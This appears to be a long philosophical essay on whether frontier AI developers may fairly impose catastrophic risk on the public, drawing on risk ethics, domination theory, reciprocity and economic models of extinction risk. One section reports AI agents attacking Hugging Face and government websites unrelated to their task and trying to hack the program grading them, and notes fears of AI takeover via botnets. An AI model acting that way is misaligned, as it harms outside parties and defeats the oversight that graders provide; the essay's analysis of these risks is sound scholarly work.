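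*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) builds a three-step method on these roles. An analyst first identifies the people concerned and assigns them roles. She then classifies the roles in more detail and looks for ethically problematic combinations. In the third step, she weighs risks against benefits for each individual and examines how both are distributed, what rights people have, and who has power over whom. She also considers subsidiary roles, such as those of experts and journalists. Hansson wants the method to supplement ordinary risk analysis, since someone still has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.

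Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) use a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff to examine who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk when AI is used. Some combinations of these three roles are fairly harmless. For example, Microsoft has promised to pay the legal costs of users whose work with some of its AI tools infringes copyright, so the company decides and bears the risk while the users benefit. It is more worrying when one party decides and benefits while another bears the risk. This creates a moral hazard, because the decision-maker has less reason to hold back.

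The table shows who has each role in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of companies build. These roles apply to a risk that reaches everyone, like the AI-assisted virus in the earlier example.

| Group | Exposed | Benefits | Decides how much risk to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's leaders and owners | Yes | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Customers | Yes | Yes | No, only whether to buy |
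| Officials with authority over the developer | Yes | Perhaps | Partly |
| People who never use the system | **Yes** | Perhaps indirectly | **No** |
| People in countries with no authority over the developer | **Yes** | Varies | **No** |
| Future people | **Yes** | Unknown | **No** |

The bold entries mark the worrying combination. The developer's leaders could catch the virus too, so they have a selfish reason to be careful, and in this respect the case differs slightly from the usual moral hazard. But they also risk everyone else's lives, and they use their own judgment of whether the gain is worth it. Customers have only a little more influence than people who never use the system, and a customer who cancels her subscription is still exposed to the virus.

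### Risk as domination

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit one couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. The cars didn't injure any of the protesters, yet their complaint seems reasonable. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) offers an explanation of what is wrong with such cases.

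Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on republican political theory, in which being free means not living at the mercy of someone else's will. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with him, but he is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of this view, calls power arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control how it is used, so its holder can interfere at will and with impunity. People are dominated when they are subject to such power.

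The three features of a dominating risk imposition are dependency, arbitrariness and a difference in power. The companies testing cars in Arizona had moved there from states with stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. A resident could avoid the cars only by keeping off the streets, so her safety depended on decisions she couldn't influence.

Other philosophers have connected risk with freedom. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a death trap in someone's way, since both leave her with fewer safe options. Maria Paola Ferretti similarly holds that a risk wrongs people by reducing the options open to them. Both consider what a risk does to a person's actual options, whereas on the domination account she may have a complaint even before anyone takes an option from her, because someone could do so whenever they liked. She may therefore have to stay indoors,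 for example, or keep on good terms with whoever controls the danger.

Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add to Hansson's condition a requirement that the system of risk-taking not involve domination. They also doubt that compensation is enough, because people can remain dominated after receiving money. This fits the neighbours in *Boomer*, who were paid for the cement dust but lost the power to refuse it.

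Reciprocity is not enough to make imposing a risk permissible on this account either. When two drunk drivers meet on the road, each endangers the other's life, and Maheshwari and Nyholm count this as domination between equals. That is hard to reconcile with their view that a difference in power is a core feature of domination. Still, treating the case as domination explains why many people condemn mutual recklessness even when the risks are equal.

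But if two drunk drivers dominate each other, two sober ones seem to as well, since each depends somewhat on the other's will. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination gives only some reason against everyday risks, and that the benefits of driving often outweigh it. This reply brings back the exemption problem, since we again need to know which benefits are large enough. It also fits badly with their claim that a dominating relationship is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. Their point that arbitrariness comes in degrees offers a better reply. Karin needs a licence, has to obey speed limits, and can go to prison if she drives recklessly, so her power over Maja is far from unchecked.

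Another objection is that the risk may only be a symptom of domination. During the pandemic, contractors in San Francisco sent cleaners into offices without telling them that infected people had been there. If employers already dominate such workers, perhaps the relationship wronged them and the risk added nothing. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that the risk can deepen domination or extend it from a worker's pay to her health. The objection is weaker in the case of AI developers, who mostly had no prior power over the strangers they now endanger.

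The account is also incomplete. Pettit developed it for relations between adults, so it doesn't readily explain what is wrong with endangering a baby. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that some risks are wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. Babies and future people could have a say only through someone who speaks for them.

### Effective rules or control by the exposed

Douglas and colleagues use the domination account to distinguish a robotaxi's passengers from other road users. The passengers depend on the developer, but they chose to ride and the developer is accountable to them, so it doesn't dominate them. Pedestrians and other drivers can keep the robotaxi off their roads only by campaigning to change the law. Within the limits of traffic law, the developer decides how the robotaxi behaves around them, and so dominates them.

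Some argue that a developer's responsibilities can prevent dependency from turning into domination. On this view, the developer should reduce the risks, explain its decisions and accept blame when it fails. This is persuasive if somebody can enforce those responsibilities. A kind master also has moral duties to the man he enslaves, starting with a duty to free him, but those duties don't make the man any less dependent on the master's will.

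How much enforcement is needed depends on what makes power arbitrary. Douglas and colleagues quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who holds that power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective, commonly known rules constrain it. A strict regulator could satisfy this definition even if the people it protected had no influence over it. Pettit's definition requires the people exposed to have some control themselves. Someone who agrees with Lovett could therefore accept good regulation by foreign officials, while someone who agrees with Pettit would ask how those officials are accountable to the people exposed.

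### A benevolent and careful developer

Suppose Ingrid runs an AI company. She wants everyone to benefit, shares the gains widely, spends heavily on safety and keeps each person's risk of death at one in a million. No law limits her and nobody outside the company can overrule her. If only people's prospects and fair shares mattered, Maja, who is exposed to this risk, would have no complaint.

On the domination account, Maja does have a complaint. Ingrid may change her mind, or the owners may replace her with someone less careful. The comparison with the kind master is strained, because he controls nearly every part of a slave's life and Ingrid controls only one danger. But that danger threatens Maja's life, and she can't escape it.

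Now suppose the only alternative is an elected agency that would build the same system at a risk of one in 1,000. Having a say would then make Maja a thousand times more likely to die, and it would be odd for her to insist on it. So domination seems to be a real complaint that a large enough difference in safety can outweigh.

However, Ingrid can usually avoid this choice. She can keep her safety measures and also give an outside body the power to stop her. If she is as careful as she believes, it will seldom need to. Outsiders could also check her claims, which matters because a careless developer may describe itself the same way. Ingrid's best reason to refuse is that the body might stop her while a careless rival carried on, but this worry, though serious, supports binding both companies.

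### Who decides about frontier AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In the planning stage, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable and which stakeholders to engage. If a developer consults the public only after this stage, people can comment only on whether the developer meets the standard it has already set.

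Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier AI, and that newer safety practices may even undermine established risk management. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so the exposed lack information that one of the seven questions covers. The actors Ziosi and colleagues consider best placed to solve such problems include developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators, but not the exposed public. They also leave out consultation to keep their work manageable. The role of the exposed therefore goes largely unexamined, though this needn't reflect a view about who should decide.

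A company's own safety framework sets out when it will hold back a model, but if the company can rewrite the framework, everyone else still depends on its will. A voluntary accord with a government makes breaking a promise more embarrassing, but the company faces no legal penalty for doing so. Evaluators embedded in the company may find dangers that its staff have missed, and they check its power if they can publish their findings or stop a release. But they give the people exposed to the risk a say only if they also answer to those people.

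Binding law can give those exposed more of a say. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including some in employment and critical infrastructure. People in the EU elect the parliament that helped pass it and can press for stricter limits. Their influence is indirect and shared with hundreds of millions of others, but Hansson's rule allows for that. Someone in Nairobi could catch the same virus but has no vote in Europe or the United States.

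An opinion poll can include people in Nairobi, but no developer has to act on the result. Respondents also usually assess proposals that somebody else has drafted, which was Hansson's main complaint about consent. A panel of randomly chosen people from many countries, with expert help, could propose its own limits. The panel would have some influence if developers had to answer it publicly before training a new model, and considerably more if it could take an unsatisfactory answer to a body with the power to stop them.

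## Whether frontier AI risk is reciprocal

People would have less to complain about if they endangered AI developers as much as developers endanger them. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that anyone whose ethics is deontological, or based on duties rather than consequences, would find it hard to oppose advanced AI "without hypocrisy", since building it only raises the possibility that people may die. Driving raises that possibility too. But on Fletcher's principle, careful drivers owe one another nothing because they impose roughly equal risks on one another. The charge of hypocrisy therefore depends partly on whether frontier AI developers and the people they endanger also impose roughly equal risks on each other.

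### What experts fear

Only a few companies build frontier AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists three dangers: losing control of AI systems, people misusing them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 such risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. The rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million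 deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The experts did this twice. They first assumed that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
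|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With new measures, five were still above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

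The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to the risks and how responsible each was for dealing with them. They considered AI users and the affected public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave the public little or moderate responsibility. They assigned most of it to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They typically rated the developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine divide vulnerability and responsibility in a similar way, so the division isn't unfair in itself. But in those industries, binding standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to protect the vulnerable ones, and comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

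### Whether the estimates are reliable

Sceptics can base much of their case on limitations that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and each rated only the risks they knew best. The panellists had no record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though some used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

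The definition of catastrophe is also broad. A $100 billion loss counts even if nobody dies, so two experts who both answered 20 per cent may have imagined very different events. Adding the percentages together would be a mistake because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could come under either of the first two rows of the table.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that nobody has reliable probabilities for what a new model will do. But in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he argues that developers must show that the risk is small before they release one. This fits Hansson's condition, under which Nils could not rely on ignorance of what his plant does to Maja.

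### Degree and order

Fletcher's test compares two risks, so it needs much less than an exact probability. Suppose the catastrophe in the table's first row would kill exactly a million people. A 21.5 per cent chance over five years means 43,000 expected deaths a year, so each of the world's eight billion people would run a yearly risk of about 5 in a million. The yearly risk of dying on the road is about 140 in a million, so by this measure frontier AI looks much less dangerous than traffic.

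But many people create the risk on the roads. If a billion people drive, each causes about 0.001 expected deaths a year, whereas five companies creating the AI risk in equal parts would each cause 8,600. The exposure is very unequal in degree even if the experts' estimate is a hundred times too high, because each company would still cause 86 expected deaths a year, while Maja, on her bicycle, causes almost none. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, even a 1 per cent chance of it over five years would give each person a yearly risk of death of 2,000 in a million, about 14 times the risk from traffic.

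The risk also seems "different in order", whether Fletcher meant magnitude or kind by that phrase. A driver may kill several people in a crash, but the survivors can still treat the injured and make the driver's insurer pay. An engineered virus could kill people on every continent at once. A developer might describe both driving and AI development more broadly, as using technology that sometimes endangers others, but the risks would still differ as much in degree.

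### Agents that broke into other people's systems

Some one-way exposure has already happened. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents happened there too. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, citing Euronews, reports that the two companies' agents also broke into American and Australian government websites.

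People who use an Australian government website don't send agents into OpenAI's computers, so the risk isn't reciprocal. Hugging Face's case is less clear, because people can misuse the models it hosts and some of that risk may fall on OpenAI. The incidents are also better evidence of who bears the risk than of how large it is. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Delphi study would count that as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

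### Developers run the same risk

Developers can answer that they would die in a global catastrophe too. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver would die with his passengers, but hardly anyone would think this entitles him to jump. The driver at least asks his passengers first, whereas Häggström points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

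The passengers share the driver's danger, but they don't endanger him in return. When people exchange risks, each can make the other safer by stopping what they are doing. Karin would be safer if Olof stopped driving, and he would be safer if she did. Suppose Ingrid's company builds a model with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Ingrid and Maja face exactly the same risk, so an ex ante egalitarian has no complaint about its distribution. But the risk is still nonreciprocal, because Ingrid created it for both of them and Maja can't make Ingrid comparably safer by stopping anything she does.

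Ingrid's own exposure does suggest that she sincerely thinks the risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. His own is 2 per cent, partly because he hopes AI will protect people from other dangers. If Ingrid agrees, she can honestly say that she is treating Maja's life as she treats her own. But Ingrid's willingness to take the risk doesn't commit Maja to taking it, and Maja may want to accept much less.

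Smaller catastrophes don't endanger everyone equally either. If a cyberattack cut off the electricity for a month, a rich company would probably cope better than Maja.

### Anyone may build a frontier model

Few laws prevent Maja from training a frontier model, but this formal permission is of little use to her without enormous capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, while Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race among a handful of companies. On either account, nearly everyone exposed to the risk is unable to impose it. Maja is in a worse position than the man in *Losee*, who could probably have afforded his own boiler.

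The result would be worse if many more people could use the permission. Häggström warns that if a 2 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, developers will apply the same limit to the next model and to their competitors' models. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of extinction passes 50 per cent after 35 releases (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51).

Restricting the permission might therefore be better for people who could never use it. Amodei wants binding rules that apply only to frontier companies. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's science and technology council, calls this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. This is a reasonable worry about competition, especially since Amodei doesn't define which companies would count as frontier developers,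 but it is a complaint on behalf of people who want to build AI, which Maja doesn't want to do.

### Rivals endanger one another

Actual reciprocity is more plausible between developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI each risk releasing a dangerous model, they expose each other's staff to roughly equal risks. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On Fletcher's principle, two companies in such a race may have no claim against each other, like two negligent drivers who collide.

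This doesn't help a pedestrian whom the drivers hit. Maja isn't in the race, and neither are most people who work for other companies. Describing the race as one between countries doesn't help much, because two governments can impose a risk on each other without their citizens doing so. It also leaves out countries that build no frontier models. Someone in Nairobi could die because of a race between the United States and China in which Kenya took no part.

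Developers also defend their part in the race by arguing that someone else would build the technology if they stopped. Häggström thinks this explains their behaviour without excusing it. He compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by refusing to cooperate but both would do better if both cooperated. If every company could use the excuse, none would be responsible for a race they could end together.

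Amodei offers a more serious version of this defence, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. If that is right, a careful American developer may protect Maja from something worse. But this justifies the risk by its effects, not by reciprocity, and it depends on whether racing makes her safer. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since the panel treats competition between developers as a major source of danger in its estimates.

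### Repayment through knowledge and taxes

The public might instead benefit indirectly, for example through published research and taxes on AI companies' profits. Hansson's condition allows for this kind of exchange, but Fletcher's test does not, because a person who receives money or knowledge still does not endanger the developer.

Even judged as indirect reciprocity, the benefits are unevenly spread. The taxes mostly go to governments in the countries where the companies operate, and people elsewhere may never receive any of the money. Knowledge spreads further than tax revenue, and Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, which would help everyone if it made their models less dangerous. But making an industry's own products less dangerous is poor compensation for exposing people to them. New medicines would be a more convincing example, provided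 that they reach the people who bear the risk.

### What slowing down would change

Within a nine-hour period in September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

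In November, Amodei called for legislation that would let regulators block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is trying a 14-day wait of its own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

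Coordinated pacing is reciprocal among the companies, which exchange restraint with one another. Maja benefits, perhaps greatly, as a pedestrian does when two racing drivers agree to slow down. If pacing made the risk small enough, that risk might even count among the background risks, such as those from pets, that Fletcher thinks offset one another as a class. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

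So far, most of the restraint is voluntary. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break antitrust law, which is one reason they want governments to require a slowdown. Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but thezvi says it isn't the full employee-like access the companies promised.

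Liability could shift more of the burden to developers. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, which is the negligence standard. Since the risk is nonreciprocal, Fletcher's principle supports strict liability instead, at least for losses that a developer can repay.

A global agreement could go further than either by letting the governments of more of the exposed people help set the limits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a pact to keep humans in control of AI. If such a pact gave Kenya a real vote on how much risk was acceptable, someone in Nairobi would have some influence over the danger, but she still wouldn't be imposing a comparable risk on anyone else.

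No reform could make the risk reciprocal, and it would be foolish to try, because a person exposed to it could restore the balance herself only by building something equally dangerous. Babies and future people couldn't do even that. If developers may expose such people to the risk, it must be because the risk is very small or because those people get enough in return.

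## Who gains from frontier AI and whether the gains cover the risk

OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15 per cent of the world's population. That includes both people who ask a chatbot one question a week and people who work with it all day. Many users gain more than they pay. If a user pays $20 a month for a subscription that is worth $30 to her, she gains $10, which economists call consumer surplus. If she uses a free version, her gain is the full value she gets from it. People who never use AI can also gain, for example when it helps their doctor reach the right diagnosis.

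Owners can gain far more per person, though much of this depends on future profits. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, or about $10 for each person in the world if divided equally. Other people may lose even without a catastrophe. Häggström expects successful AI to disrupt work in every sector. A translator who lost half her income to a language model would bear that loss on top of the risk, and a free chatbot might not compensate her for either.

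Present gains also do little to justify future risks, because they come from existing models, which people could keep using if developers stopped building more dangerous ones. Any further risk has to be justified by what the next models would add. The largest promised gains are faster economic growth and medicines that let people live much longer.

### What one exposed person would need

An added 1 per cent chance of dying soon shortens expected life by 0.4 years for someone with 40 years left, but by only 0.08 years, or about a month, for someone with 8 years left.

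The loss can also be measured in money. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. Jones (2025) uses this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. At the same rate, $10 would cover a risk of one in a million. But these values reflect American incomes. A poor person would pay less to avoid the same risk because she has less money, even though she has as much life to lose, so years of life are a better unit for comparing losses between people.

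Suppose a new AI system would lead to treatments that add one year to the life of anyone who gets them. Maja, who has 40 years left, would get them, and so would her aunt Greta, who has 8. Amina is Maja's age but lives in a country where she has only a one-in-five chance of getting them. We calculate each woman's expected remaining life by multiplying her chance of surviving the system's release by the years she could then expect. The table shows how the release changes this figure at two levels of risk.

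| | 1% risk of death | 5% risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Maja | +0.59 years | −1.05 years |
| Greta | +0.91 years | +0.55 years |
| Amina | −0.20 years | −1.81 years |

At a 1 per cent risk, the three women gain 0.43 years on average, but Amina loses. The system therefore fails Hansson's requirement that a practice benefit each person it exposes to risk, unless Amina receives some other benefit. At a 5 per cent risk, only Greta gains.

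Whether the gains cover the risk also depends on a person's attitude to risk. At a 1 per cent chance of death, Maja gains 0.99 expected years from the treatments and loses 0.4 from the risk. If she were cautious enough to weigh that loss three times as heavily, it would count as 1.2 years, more than her gain, and she would reject the system.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and society decides how long to run it. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less, so staying alive becomes relatively more important. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption.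 It is worth running the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, an assumption economists call log utility. The ratio then rises slowly, reaching 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction is about one in three (1 − e^−0.4). But if extra consumption loses its value faster and wellbeing has an upper limit (a risk aversion of 2, in Jones's terms), society should stop after about four and a half years. By then, consumption would have risen by 57 per cent and society would have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start, even under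 log utility.

Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. More generally, he finds that how much risk to accept depends heavily on how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have plenty. In his second model, where the risk comes all at once, a society with a risk aversion of 2 should accept at most a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction for 10 per cent growth, and at most 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when extra consumption loses its value this quickly, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

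If AI also halved the yearly death rate, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's second model would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. This is because extra years of life don't lose value as people get more of them, the way extra cars do, and they directly make up for years that people might lose.

Both models assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the growth never reached Amina, running the AI for 40 years would expose her to a one-in-three chance of death and leave her no richer. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption does more for them. This is true if they would share in the growth, but their willingness partly reflects how bad their alternatives are, as it did for the residents of Alder who would have taken the incinerator for the lowest price. Richer countries could raise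 Amina's consumption without risking her life.

### A risky operation

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the strongest argument that AI risk can benefit the people exposed to it. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes dramatically. His argument rests only on the interests of existing people.

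Suppose superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, people would live about another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97 per cent.

That figure depends on the size of the promised benefit. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33 per cent. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that most people don't value life this way, since few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He allows for this in later versions of the model, where the best time to launch is somewhat later but still often within a few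 years.

In those versions, society can wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly death rate now and *m*₁ her death rate after a successful launch, and let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Her expected remaining life is longest if the launch takes place when that risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already lower, she does best with an immediate launch. Bostrom applies this formula to the average person, but applying it to individuals shows how far their interests diverge. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, so that *r* is about 0.69. For Maja, *m*₀ is 1/40, and the best time to launch is after about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4 per cent. For Greta, *m*₀ is 1/8, and the best time is after five months, when the risk is 15 per cent. For someone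 who would never get the treatments, *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and the formula gives zero, so any launch that still carries a risk is bad for her.

Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people should. He adds that giving extra weight to the worse off would therefore favour launching sooner. This seems right for Greta. For poor people, it depends on whether they would get the treatments, and his models assume that everyone does.

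The comparison with surgery also leaves out that a surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed to the operation and will benefit if it succeeds, which is part of what makes surgery permissible. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, leaves out future generations, and ignores what people actually want. He suspects that ordinary people would be astonished to be asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that they haven't thought carefully about how many years they stand to gain. But even if he were right about their interests, that wouldn't entitle a company to impose the risk on them without asking.

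Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly describes the focus on existing people as one possible part of a more complex view. The argument still matters to fairness-based theories because, like them, it appeals to the advantage of each person exposed to the risk.

### Slower and safer AI as the baseline

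Bostrom's 97 per cent figure and Jones's cut-offs come from comparing AI with no AI. As with fast traffic, people can be better off with a practice than without it and still be worse off than under a feasible alternative.

Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to Maja's life and to Greta's, but Amina would never get the treatments. The risk again starts at 20 per cent and halves every year. The table shows each woman's expected remaining years, allowing for the chance that she dies of something else while waiting.

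| | Never launch | Launch now (20% risk) | Wait one year (10%) | Wait four years (1.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maja | 40.0 | 48.0 | 53.7 | 57.4 |
| Greta | 8.0 | 22.4 | 23.2 | 19.9 |
| Amina | 40.0 | 32.0 | 36.1 | 39.5 |

An immediate launch gives Maja 8 more years than never launching, but over 9 fewer than waiting four years. All three women would be better off waiting one year than launching now, so if that delay were feasible, nobody could argue that an immediate launch was to the women's advantage.

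The choice between waiting one year and waiting four is harder. The longer wait gives Maja nearly four more years but takes more than three from Greta, who is less able to bear the loss. Every launch in the table leaves Amina worse off than no launch, so delay can't solve her problem. If the developers made sure she got the treatments, her row would be the same as Maja's. Working out how to deliver them could therefore do more to make the launch fair to her than further safety work.

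The growth models depend on the baseline too. In Jones's first model, consumption doesn't grow at all without AI. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* by adding growth from other sources and pauses for safety research. If people would get richer anyway, AI adds less, so society should accept less risk for it.

A slower path is a fair baseline only if it is available, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving, so that progress would be dangerously fast when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which would be very bad for Greta. He thinks a short pause would do the most good after developers have built a system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself.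 He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This depends on developers being willing to wait when their rivals may be about to overtake them.

Society can also pay for safety instead of waiting. Jones (2025) assumes a 1 per cent extinction risk over ten years, which enough spending could halve. Under his standard assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so he also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of income, though in a third of the simulations it was zero because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. These results count only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government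 spending against catastrophes, without appealing to future generations.

However, better safety techniques don't always make people safer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. If a new technique halved the danger, a selfish developer might release a system it would otherwise have held back, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Maja benefits from safety research only if the developer uses it to reduce the risk rather than to release more powerful systems at the same risk.

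### The Faust parameter

Häggström's taxi driver, who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, seems reckless because his passengers would save only five minutes. Defenders of AI can change the story so that the passengers are dying and the hospital is across the bridge. A 1 per cent chance of a fatal crash might then be worth taking. Even then, the driver should ask them first, and wait if the bridge will come down in time. The case is therefore more useful for showing what a driver owes his passengers, even when the gains are large, than for judging how large the gains are.

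Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter, the highest extinction risk a person would accept for advanced AI, depends on what that person expects to gain. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but he puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 per cent. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

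As Häggström warned, a risk limit of 2 per cent is far too high if developers apply it to each release separately. One release at that risk would reduce Maja's life expectancy by 0.8 years, but 35 independent ones would reduce it by about 20. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2 per cent, the risk from each would have to be only about one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. If several systems turned out to be safe, that would be some evidence that the next similar one was safe, and the total risk would be lower. But later systems will probably be more capable, which could make each release more dangerous than the last. Developers also can't count the same benefit twice. If the first system has already cured cancer, a different benefit has to justify the risk of the second.

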